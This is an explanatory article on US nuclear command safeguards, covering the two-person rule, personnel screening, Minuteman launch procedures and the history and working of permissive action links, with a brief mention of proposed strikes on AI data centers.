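# Two-person rules and coded locks as brakes on the use of weapons, from nuclear missiles to strikes on AI data centers

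## What problem are these brakes meant to solve?

The United States uses the two-person rule and the permissive action link, among other means, to try to stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a valid order. Under the two-person rule, at least two screened and qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong act by the other. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded device, in or attached to a weapon, that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Both definitions follow *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters. American forces have used both brakes since the 1960s. The acts these brakes can stop depend on where they apply in the steps between a president's decision and an explosion.

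### From order to detonation

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, which means no one else has to consent. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the president. If warning systems report an attack, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the country's top military officers, who explain the attack and the options. A military aide stays close by with a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The president can choose one of these or, if time allows, ask for another. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

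Next, the president gives officers at the Pentagon a set of personal codes so that they can authenticate the order. The codes are reportedly printed on a card that the president always carries. The president then sends the order to those officers and to US Strategic Command, which prepares the launch. An "emergency action message" carries the authorization to the crews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's use of this authority.

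The crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines need a code from outside before they can launch. Bomber crews also need one to operate the circuit that pre-arms their bombs and cruise missiles. The Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines pre-arming as setting up a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it will start the sequence that produces a nuclear detonation. These codes act on the missile system or the aircraft, so they differ from a lock inside the warhead.

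Finally the weapon arms, which means that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system. In modern American designs, two switches called stronglinks prevent arming until both unlock. One unlocks only for a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which a person has to enter because designers do not store it in the weapon. The other unlocks when sensors register the expected flight. A ballistic missile's warhead, for example, should not go off unless it has left the atmosphere and re-entered it.

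So every stage has a check. The personal codes show that the order came from the president, the launch code keeps a crew from acting before the order arrives, and the stronglinks check for human intent and real flight. None of these checks tests whether the president had a good reason for the order.

### Always, never and civilian control

The designers of this chain had to ensure that a nuclear weapon would always work when the president properly ordered its use, and never otherwise. A measure that serves one of these demands can undermine the other. Peter Feaver, a Duke University scholar of civil-military relations, called this the always/never dilemma in his Senate committee testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). His case for "always" is deterrence, since an enemy who believed that a clever first strike could make the American arsenal unusable would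 have a strong reason to strike first, and early. His case for "never" is that even one detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilization.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter by Feaver and Geers comparing nuclear and cyber command, adds a third demand, that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. This demand goes further than "never". If a country lawfully handed the whole decision to careful, perfectly disciplined generals, its weapons might always work on command and never go off by accident or against orders, but its elected leaders would have no say in a nuclear war.

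The early American bombs show how these demands can conflict. Their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that produces the nuclear explosion, came in a separate capsule. Stevens (2001), an engineer who spent three decades on weapon safety, recounts in the history *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that civilian agents of the Atomic Energy Commission held the capsules in a facility near the bombs. Crews were to insert a capsule in the aircraft's bomb bay, and only in preparation for war. This arrangement served "never" and civilian control very well. A bomb without its capsule could not produce a nuclear explosion however badly anyone treated it, and an officer who wanted to misuse one first had to get the capsule from a civilian.

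This safeguard made it harder to keep the bombs always ready for use. Final assembly took time, and the batteries needed charging and then lasted less than a month once installed. The armed services accepted these limits while they expected a long warning before any attack. By the mid-1950s they wanted higher yields from scarce material and less preparation before a strike, so designers turned to the sealed pit, in which the factory encloses the fissile material inside the high explosive. The new weapon was quicker to use for anyone who had it, authorized or not.

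Pre-delegation, which gives commanders permission in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions, makes the same kind of trade. It protects the "always" demand if an attack kills the president, but Feaver and Geers judge that it does so at the expense of the other two demands.

Feaver thinks the dilemma has no permanent solution, because the right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world. He also warns people who would settle it with better hardware that the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to devise work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about or understand. He calls this the "paradox of control". A brake that looks strong on paper may therefore be weak in the field, and an outsider will have trouble telling whether it is.

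### Safety, security and use control

Weapon engineers divide the work of "never" into three parts, according to what might go wrong.

Safety measures guard against accidents such as fires, plane crashes and lightning strikes. American design requirements limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in ordinary storage and handling, and to one in a million in a credible accident. The stronglinks are safety devices, even though a switch that operates only on a code-like pattern resembles a lock. Designers choose the pattern so that lightning or static electricity cannot reproduce it. They also add "weaklinks", parts that are needed for detonation and fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before its barriers give way.

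Security measures aim to prevent theft, sabotage and unauthorized access through guards, barriers, patrols and staff screening. The Defense Department's standard is to deny access and, if that fails, to regain control of the weapon immediately by any action necessary.

Use control is meant to work after physical security has failed. Stevens defines it as the probability that an adversary could then produce a nuclear detonation. He adds that this probability has no meaningful general value because it depends on the adversary, so engineers analyze particular threats. The department defines use control as measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. Delay is useful if guards are already on their way to retake the weapon. The department's glossary explains "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, which does not guarantee that the event will not happen.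 Not every American weapon has every use-control feature.

The three categories overlap. The handbook lists the two-person rule under security, for example, but the rule also guards against misuse by insiders who are authorized to be in the room. PALs fall clearly under use control, and they depend on the fact that a person can possess a nuclear weapon without being able to use it.

A nuclear weapon detonates as designed only when a complete set of conditions is met. If one of them is kept somewhere else, the holder has a dangerous object that will not detonate as designed. The capsule was a physical part that could be kept away from the bomb, and a coded lock applies the same idea to information. A distant headquarters can send a code to a crew in moments, whereas somebody has to carry a capsule to the bomb. A coded lock therefore interferes less with "always" than the capsule did, though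 the crew still can't use the weapon until the code gets through.

The sealed pit had removed the physical separation just as the United States was moving weapons abroad. Stevens dates serious concern about use control to the late 1950s, when Americans recognized the risks of placing nuclear weapons in other NATO countries. Feaver writes that later in the Cold War, weapons in remote places close to possible battlefields carried PALs, which made them useless to a thief or anyone else without authorization.

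### Unauthorized use and authorized mistakes

All of these measures guard against use that the proper authority has not ordered. The Defense Department's definition of "deliberate unauthorized use" covers a nuclear detonation that the president has not authorized and any intentional arming or launch that the proper command authority has not approved.

Suppose a president orders a launch because warning systems show missiles that do not exist. The order is genuine, the personal codes match, the crews receive the message, two officers carry out their duties correctly, and any lock opens with the right code. A lock designed to stop unauthorized use would not prevent this accidental nuclear war, because by the department's definition nobody has done anything unauthorized.

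The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War. Critics of prompt launch argue that if a president had launched missiles in response to one within the half-hour flight time of a missile, it would have triggered a global nuclear war. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in about 30 minutes and missiles from submarines near the American coast in half that, which by some estimates leaves the president less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, described the system as "designed for speed and decisiveness", with no provision for debating the decision.

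Defenders of the present arrangement reasonably reply that the president does not have to launch on warning, since missile submarines might well survive an attack and could retaliate afterwards. They also doubt that a president and advisers would today read ambiguous signals as an all-out strike. Both points make a mistaken launch less likely, but they depend on the president choosing to wait, and no lock or crew procedure forces the president to do so. Military officers must refuse an illegal order, but an order to answer what looks like a nuclear attack may be legal even when it is mistaken.

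The debate over reform has moved in the same direction. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that past reforms were meant to prevent launches by rogue commanders and errors in silos, submarines and bombers, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike. The debate also includes two further brakes, a waiting period and a second political approval. Under a proposal known as "decide under attack", the president would choose to retaliate but order the military to wait until a set later hour. A second approval could mean requiring additional cabinet officials to certify a launch order in certain circumstances.

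The table compares these two with the older brakes. It leaves out accidents, which are a matter for safety engineering.

| Brake | Someone acts without a valid order | The president orders a launch on a false warning | The president orders an unwise strike on accurate information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person at the weapon | Helps, unless the two collude | Not designed for this | Not designed for this |
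| Coded lock | Helps, as long as the holder lacks the code | No help | No help |
| Waiting period | Little help: a rogue actor can ignore it unless it is built into the weapon | Helps, if better information arrives in time | May help, by allowing second thoughts |
| Second political approval | Little help: a rogue actor does not ask | Helps only if the second official doubts the warning | Helps, if the second official judges independently |

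The brakes that address mistakes also do the most to undermine "always", since a real attack could hit before a deadline passed or a second person signed. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt "decide under attack" because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies. Feaver regards extra time for deliberation as the best thing a reform can provide, but he cautions that a reform that left the arsenal unusable in a crisis could make nuclear war more likely.

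The question now applies to cyber tools because, as Feaver and Geers argue, defenders in cyber conflict face the same speed, surprise and dependence on specialists that led presidents to consider authorizing others in advance to use nuclear weapons. It also applies to AI data centers because some strategists now propose that states sabotage or strike a rival's data centers. A rogue officer could do that without permission, or a government could order it through all the proper channels because it misjudged what the rival was building.

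## How does the two-person rule work?

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the two-person rule is meant to minimize and detect opportunities for a person acting alone to make an error or do something unauthorized with a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or a "critical component". Critical components include missile guidance sets and some of the equipment that handles launch codes.

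### Who counts as the second person

The Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to hold a reliability certification, know the safety and security requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, have completed the training, and have been assigned to that task. A bomb technician therefore can't be the second person for work on a missile guidance set without knowing that job well enough to notice a mistake. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance to an area can't form one with somebody inside it.

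A no-lone zone is a place where nobody may be alone. The Air Force marks these zones at the inner entrance and forbids signs outside. An unqualified person may enter to do a specific job, but only with a two-person team as escort, and the escorts must understand the work well enough to recognize an error.

A violation occurs once a lone person in the zone has had the chance to tamper with something, even if that person touched nothing. Team members may briefly lose sight of each other if neither could do any harm in the meantime. For example, one of them may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon. The Air Force also allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the security of the weapon, but a war exercise does not count.

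Locks and seals protect critical components when the team leaves. One approved method is to store them in a vault with two padlocks at every entrance, where no individual can open both. Another is to use seals that show whether anyone has opened a component.

A partner can detect only what he or she understands, so the other member's expertise can be a danger. The Department of Defense bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's protections, from two-person teams that could give access to a weapon. The department does not explain why, but a partner might well fail to recognize what such a person was doing.

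### Where the rule came from

In the later 1950s, sealed weapons replaced those that needed a capsule held by civilians. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, studied how one disturbed or disobedient person might set off a weapon. They recommended that the military leave nobody alone with a weapon and screen the people who had access. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles, adopted the two-person rule around the same time.

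In 1960, the Defense Department drew up its general standards for nuclear surety, its term for safety, security and control together. One standard calls for measures to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without proper orders, and the two-person rule is one such measure. According to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards did not change in substance until the new version, which has been in force since December 2024. It covers unauthorized actions by "physical or digital means".

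The Minuteman missile entered service in the early 1960s. Its designers built the two-person rule into the equipment by placing the launch controls too far apart for one person to work them all.

### Screening the people

The two-person rule offers little protection if both people are unstable, so the military screens everyone who has access to nuclear weapons through the Personnel Reliability Program. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025) lists the program's four criteria. A candidate must be dependable, alert and technically proficient; able to adapt, including in emergencies; emotionally stable, with sound judgment and allegiance to the United States; and positive about nuclear weapons duty.

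Screening continues after a person is accepted. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a certifying official must observe each member frequently and combine those observations with reports from colleagues. Members agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records. They must also report anything about themselves or others in the program that might affect reliability. The official can suspend a member from nuclear duties, for example during a course of medication, or begin to revoke the member's certification.

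Much of the program depends on candor. An officer who admits to a drinking problem may lose his job, and so may a friend he reports. The program can't easily detect a problem that a whole group has decided to keep quiet about, as a group of missile officers did in the years before 2014.

The program also serves the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from the public affairs office of a missile wing in Wyoming, the program removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force does not intend the second officer to refuse a launch order on grounds of conscience.

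### A Minuteman launch, step by step

A Minuteman III crew consists of two officers, a commander and a deputy, who work in an underground launch control center miles from the missiles. Each squadron has five of these centers and 50 silos, and any center can send commands to all 50 silos.

The crew spends nearly all its time waiting and watching. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), a two-person team checks the seals on the launch panels and other sensitive equipment at every crew change. One officer at a time may sleep, a practice that dates from an equipment change in 1977. But both must be awake if the container of authenticators is open, the code cards are out, a seal is in doubt or the blast door is unsecured.

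An order arrives as a coded message, and both officers copy and decode it. They then open a safe that holds the authenticators, sealed material they use to check that the message is genuine. The traditional safe has two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination of only one. Both officers must authenticate the order before they send either the command to ready the missiles or the command to launch them.

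Next they ready the missiles with the enable code, which they receive from outside. Christopher Picinni, a codes officer whom Wiese interviewed, compares this step to cocking a pistol.

The crew must then turn a key and three separate switches at the same moment, which takes four hands. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference entry, describes the older and more familiar arrangement of two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. In both versions, an officer who stole the other's key or took it by force still could not complete the turn alone.

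A successful key turn sends the missiles one "launch vote", and they normally need a second vote from a crew in another center before they launch. That crew receives and authenticates the order for itself, so an ordinary launch takes at least four officers in two places.

### What the other centers can do

The other crews in the squadron can also stop a launch. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor each silo and inhibit a launch from it. If a crew sees signs of an unauthorized command to ready or launch a missile, it must begin the inhibit procedure at once.

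The safety rules seem to imply that one crew could eventually launch a missile by itself if nobody canceled its vote, although Picinni says it can't. The rules require the missile system's "one-vote timer" to run for at least 30 minutes, so that crews in other centers have time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it. The timer would make little sense if a single vote could never take effect. Presumably the system allows this so that a single center that survived an attack could still carry out a valid order. In peacetime, the protection against a rogue crew would then come from the half hour in which a crew in any other working center can cancel the launch.

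According to Wiese, several centers acting together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. An officer who refuses to turn a key withholds one crew's vote but can't stop the rest of the squadron.

The Air Force has to preserve these safeguards when equipment fails. If only one center can still monitor and inhibit a group of missiles, its crew normally clears the launch codes from its panel and keeps only the code for inhibiting. The alternative is to lock the missiles in a safe position at the silos. At higher states of readiness, commanders may instead put two full crews in the remaining center, with all four officers on duty at once, and both crews must authenticate an order. This restores the second crew, but the crews are no longer in separate places.

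Crew members on an airborne command post can also launch the missiles by radio if the ground centers can't. Normally, the ground crews keep the aircraft locked out, partly with a timer that they must not let run down without authorization. If an attack destroyed every center, the timer would run down because nobody would be left to reset it.

Elliott (2005), in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, points out that every launch procedure adds a delay that could prevent a launch. The Minuteman designers therefore spread the power to launch and the power to object over several centers, so that losing one would not by itself determine whether a launch went ahead.

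### Bombers and submarines

The same general rule covers bombers. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two authorized people for any operation involving a weapon, unless a specific safety rule provides otherwise. The crew of a large bomber can watch each other in flight, and headquarters can call the aircraft back, which it can't do with a missile.

The pilot of a single-seat fighter is alone with the bomb once the plane is airborne. The Air Force partly makes up for this on the ground. A pilot with only interim certification may not fly a single-seat aircraft that carries nuclear weapons. At allied bases where a foreign pilot would carry an American bomb, an American custodian has to stay in the area until the release is authorized. During the flight, a coded lock on the bomb has to substitute for the second person.

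On a missile submarine, officers authenticate the order together. The captain then turns a key to give permission to fire, and another officer in a different compartment pulls the trigger. More people have to cooperate than in a single Minuteman center, but they all serve under one captain on the same submarine, and no other submarine can cancel the launch. A code from outside therefore matters more on a submarine, because it is the main check that doesn't depend on the people aboard.

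### What a second person can stop

The rule works best against a person who acts alone. An officer who is malicious or has a breakdown on duty can't complete the key turn alone, and a partner who sees the attempt must act immediately to stop it. Ordinary mistakes are far more common, and catching them takes no courage. The second person only needs to know enough to notice that a colleague has skipped a line in a checklist.

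Collusion is harder to prevent, because two officers who agreed to launch could defeat the rule inside their own center, although they would still need the enable code and have to get past the other crews. Missile crews train together and work long shifts together underground, which makes such an agreement easier but also helps an officer notice when a partner is behaving strangely. The military analyzes each weapon system for ways people could cause an unauthorized launch, and the Department of Defense (2014) accepts that the chance of one "cannot be completely eliminated".

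Deference to rank is a less obvious problem. None of the Air Force's five conditions for a team member concerns rank, and one of the two officers in a launch center commands the other. A deputy may see a mistake and say nothing because the commander seems sure. The safety rules guard against one version of this. Both officers must normally stay awake when they have a visitor, and an exception is made for a senior commander only if he or she comes alone, holds a reliability certification, and knows neither the current unlock codes nor the studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen.

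Routine can also weaken the rule. A person who has inspected the same seals a thousand times without finding anything may start to sign without looking. In 2007 a bomber took off from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota with six nuclear warheads aboard after several people had failed to make checks that would have revealed them. For one kind of test on Minuteman missiles, the Air Force requires a "last look" by two people who were not on the team that prepared the silo. They have no work of their own to defend, so they are more likely to look properly.

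Neither the second person nor the equipment protects against a mistaken order. For safety design, the U.S. Air Force treats targeting data as valid once it arrives through the national command channels. If an order with the wrong target came through those channels, two careful officers would carry it out.

### The lapses of 2013 and 2014

The rule assumes that both people are competent and that each will report the other. Events in the American missile force put both assumptions in doubt.

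In the spring of 2013, commanders at Minot took 17 launch officers off duty after a poor inspection. In August, the missile wing at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana failed a nuclear surety inspection. The Air Force also disciplined officers that year over two incidents in which a crew left the blast door open while one member slept.

A larger scandal followed in January 2014. Investigators looking into illegal drugs found that launch officers at Malmstrom had been passing around answers to a monthly proficiency exam. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, at first said that 34 officers were implicated. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92, roughly half of the launch officers at the base. Some had cheated, and others had apparently known about it and not reported it. In March the Air Force removed nine commanders at Malmstrom, and the head of the wing resigned.

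The Air Force maintained that the cheating had never endangered the weapons. This claim has some merit, because the officers also trained and took tests in simulators, where a list of answers would have been little help. It is more worrying that dozens of officers cheated together and kept quiet, even though the military had screened them for integrity and required them to report on one another. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they needed 100.

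The Air Force changed the exam to pass or fail and began a program to improve working conditions. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two wider reviews, which later in 2014 criticized excessive inspections and the administrative burden of the screening program. In January 2015, the Department of Defense issued a manual that fits that criticism. It makes the commander solely accountable for judging a person's fitness and forbids the services to add their own requirements. A later revision, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, also aims to make decisions simpler and faster. Less paperwork may make officers more willing to admit their own problems, but it can't ensure that they will report a friend's.

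### Fewer launch centers

The Air Force plans to replace Minuteman III with a new missile, Sentinel. Sentinel will still require two qualified people, because the Defense Department's general safety rules apply to every nuclear weapon system. A reduction in the number of launch centers may matter more. The Air Force's 2023 plan would cut them from 45 to 24, but the Air Force has been restructuring the program since 2024 because of rising costs, so the number could change. With fewer centers, fewer crews could notice and cancel an unauthorized command, unless the new design lets each crew monitor more missiles.

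## How do coded locks on nuclear weapons work, and why were they fitted?

A second person can stop a rogue officer only if that person is present and loyal. By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly, and many of the people near those weapons answered to another government. American officials wanted a safeguard that would work even if those people took a weapon, which led to a coded lock called the permissive action link (PAL).

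### From a RAND study to a runway in Europe

In October 1958, Fred Iklé called for locks on nuclear weapons in a RAND study that also advised against leaving anyone alone with a weapon. *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) describes the study as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé later recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that one man could have set one off. Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* reproduces the passage.

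The two-person rule dealt with much of Iklé's worry about a lone individual. Locks became a government program because of America's allies. The Atomic Energy Act required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons, even those that allied forces were supposed to deliver. Under the usual compromise, the ally had the aircraft or missile and the United States kept custody of the warhead.

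The Thor missiles in Britain are the clearest example of this compromise. Between 1959 and 1963, Royal Air Force crews operated 60 of them, with American warheads, from bases in eastern England. A launch required a British officer to start the launch sequence with one key and an American officer to arm the warhead with another. This arrangement, called dual-key control, has a different purpose from the two-person rule. It allowed either government to block a launch by telling its officer not to use his key, whereas the two officers in a Minuteman center serve one government, which expects both of them to act on a valid order.

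Britain had sought a say of this kind since the Second World War. According to the National Security Archive, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec that neither country would launch a nuclear attack without the other's consent, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the arrangement by ruling out shared responsibility for the decision. NATO guidelines of 1962 required the United States only to consult its allies, and only when time permitted. A key gave an ally more control than these guidelines did, because the United States could skip the consultation if time was short.

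But the key and the officer who held it had to be at the missile, where allied troops who outnumbered him could take it. Aircraft were even harder to control. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a reprint of National Security Archive material, describes how crews had to attach weapons to foreign aircraft on alert so that the planes could react quickly. When hostilities were near, some of those weapons, such as the Genie air-to-air rocket, would leave American custody as soon as the aircraft took off.

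In November and December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to see how custody worked. On his Columbia University page about PALs, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin quotes the best-known account of what they found. In it, an allied aircraft stood on a runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to go, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

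The details of this story are uncertain. In the version that Bellovin quotes, the aircraft is "German (or Turkish)", although the sentry stands at a German airfield. Gizmodo, drawing on the National Security Archive, also places the exchange in West Germany and notes that Agnew told the story years afterwards. Better evidence supports its substance. In a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that the tour had found "very little real custody on our part". He said that the United States had, for practical purposes, handed custody to friendly nations and kept only token custody itself. He worried about sabotage in countries with unstable governments and about a "Colonel's Revolt". Holifield said that Agnew then suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

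### The prototype and Kennedy's decision

The laboratories began work at once. Sandia National Laboratories' *75th History Highlights* (2024) dates the introduction of the PAL to 1960, although it was then a prototype and a set of proposals. Agnew showed Congress an early version in a closed hearing. A two-man team would connect a decoder to the weapon by cable and turn knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each man knew only part of the code. Officials at first called the device a "prescribed action link".

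Support for coded locks grew during 1961. In July the State Department backed an "interlock" in a top-secret paper, which The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* summarizes. The department was more critical of a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on readiness and safety. In October Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) recommended remotely operated coded switches in the critical circuits of warheads and bombs. Sandia's engineers were worried about psychotic individuals and takeovers by allies, but also about a crew firing because it had bad local intelligence or misread a nearby nuclear accident.

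Nobody had yet told the designers exactly what the lock should do. Maxwell Taylor, President Kennedy's military adviser, visited the weapons laboratories and reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that the scientists were working on their own initiative and setting their own objectives. They needed to know which weapons to protect, how soon, and who in the chain of command would hold the code. Taylor found two different projects. Sandia had a simple combination lock, meant mainly for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, that would delay an intruder by two to four hours if he could take a warhead apart. The Livermore laboratory was designing a lock that would also resist tampering, but it needed several more years, and engineers could not add it to existing weapons.

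Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, put the choice to Kennedy on May 29, 1962. His memorandum, attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), distinguishes four purposes that a lock might serve, in rising order of difficulty:

1. It could guard against a single psychotic.
2. It could meet the legal and political requirement of American control.
3. It could stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle.
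4. It could make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt with the lone psychotic, at least in part. He did not think any available lock could fully prevent someone who had captured a weapon from using it. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock.

He then set out five programs for installing the available equipment quickly. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and the Atomic Energy Commission expected to finish it by June 1963. The next two covered all weapons assigned to allied forces, and differed only in whether they included those for British delivery systems based in Britain. The fourth added the weapons of American forces in NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain. The widest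 also covered those and the bombs for carrier aircraft in European waters, and would take until August 1964.

Kennedy chose the widest program on June 6, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, and ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. The memorandum does not explain why he rejected the cheaper options. Commentary in OpEdNews suggests that the narrowest one may have seemed unfair, which is plausible, since the allies would have taken locks on their weapons alone as a sign that the United States distrusted them in particular. Kennedy told the defense secretary to consult the secretary of state about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

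### The military's objections

Wiesner addressed the worry that equipment installed so hastily might make the weapons less reliable. He said the locks were simple and that, as far as he knew, everyone now agreed they would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability.

Communications were a more serious difficulty, because a locked weapon is useless until somebody sends the code, and the headquarters that holds the code may be the first thing an enemy destroys. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and soon to be NATO's supreme commander, pressed this point with the Joint Committee in September 1962. He accepted that locks had a purpose where foreign nationals might get hold of a weapon. But he did not want American troops to be unable to fire their own weapons because a nuclear explosion had wrecked a headquarters, and he warned that a device rushed into service could leave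 the United States "disarmed in effect".

He had reason to be concerned. Holifield told him that the committee had found people at one base relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records that Wiesner himself mentioned a four-hour communication delay, in a passage that is still partly secret. In 1961, Sandia's engineers had also warned that an enemy might use the control system itself to disable much of the American arsenal.

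Wiesner replied that the lock added little to the communications burden, because any system of control already required someone to transmit an order to fire, and they could send the number the same way. He added that, if necessary, commanders could give the number to the American custodian in the field, making the weapon as ready to fire as an unlocked one. This second reply met the objection but gave up much of the protection, because commanders would most want to release the numbers during a crisis, when Wiesner's third purpose, stopping unauthorized use by the forces themselves, mattered most.

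The committee that had prompted the work on locks now thought Kennedy was going too far. Holifield wanted locks to protect weapons against sabotage and seizure, but he saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay. He also disliked treating every NATO country alike. Meanwhile, the government asked Congress for $23.3 million to develop and produce the locks.

According to Bellovin, the armed services eventually accepted the locks because they gave them more freedom. In a period of tension, commanders could disperse locked weapons, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. The locks could therefore help a little with the "always" half of the always/never dilemma, though they seemed to serve only the "never" half.

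### How the lock works

The detailed designs are secret, but the principle is public. An implosion weapon needs a strong, precisely timed pulse of electricity to set off its explosives. A firing unit must first charge up to store the energy for that pulse. A PAL interrupts the arming circuits, so the firing unit never charges without the code.

Agnew's design memorandum of January 1961, which Bellovin later obtained, describes a prototype with a small decoder in a relatively inaccessible place inside the weapon. A cable runs from the decoder to a connector near the surface, where the crew can plug in a device and send the code without having to reach the decoder itself. The decoder's output switch keeps the arming circuits disconnected until the right code arrives.

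Someone could defeat a lock like this by finding the code or by bypassing the switch. Designers saw early on that bypassing was the greater danger, because the first PALs were just attached to a weapon's electrical circuits and a competent electrician might have wired around them. So they buried the device deep in the weapon, where an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach it. In later models they enclosed the PAL, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin that ruins the weapon if anyone penetrates it.

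In 1961, Livermore's scientists began work on locks that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with them, and by 1964 they had shown that this could work. In later designs, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until a factory rebuilds it. Bellovin quotes a 1987 book in which Peter Stein and Peter Feaver report a belief that even a thief with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. In 1976, when the stockpile contained more of the older locks, an admiral told Congress only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation.

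A weapon that disables itself when someone tampers with it might also do so because of a fault or a frightened crew's typing errors, leaving the crew without a weapon when a valid order came. When designers set the number of permitted tries, they have to weigh the risk of an intruder guessing the code against the risk of locking out the crew.

### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The first locks were mechanical. On some older bombs, the crew had to open a combination lock covering a socket before they could insert an arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, Wiesner planned to keep the plugs in safes that would destroy their contents if someone broke in. Later devices worked electrically, and engineers sorted them into lettered categories.

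| Type | Code | Fitted to | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Artillery shells, demolition charges, short-range missiles, some bombs | Physically blocks a socket, a cavity or the arming controls |
| Category A | Four digits (five in some accounts) | Pershing missile | Electromechanical switch; the crew plugs in a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | Bombs | Crew can unlock it from the cockpit, relock it and change the code; later models limit the tries |
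| Category C | Six digits | Little public information; perhaps a late form of B | Too many wrong codes disable the bomb |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Some bombs and shells, Lance missile | Separate codes for groups of weapons, for training and for disabling a weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Later weapons | Similar to D, with partly electronic working |

Category D introduced locks that accept several codes, so a headquarters can unlock a chosen group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. Crews can practice without handling a live code by using a training code, which produces a realistic response but unlocks nothing.

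A limit on tries keeps a thief's chance of guessing the code small. Suppose a lock takes a six-digit code and allows ten tries (the real limits are not public). There are one million possible codes, so a thief who enters ten different ones has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking the weapon. With a four-digit code the chance would be 1 in 1,000, and with twelve digits 1 in 100 billion. If any of six codes unlocks the weapon, the chance in the six-digit case rises to about 1 in 17,000.

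If a lock allows unlimited tries, a patient thief will eventually open it. At ten seconds a try, one person could work through every four-digit code in about 28 hours. Under split knowledge, two people each know half of the code. If one of them is dishonest, he could try the 100 remaining possibilities in less than 20 minutes, so his partner has to keep watching him. These figures assume that somebody chose the code at random and kept it secret.

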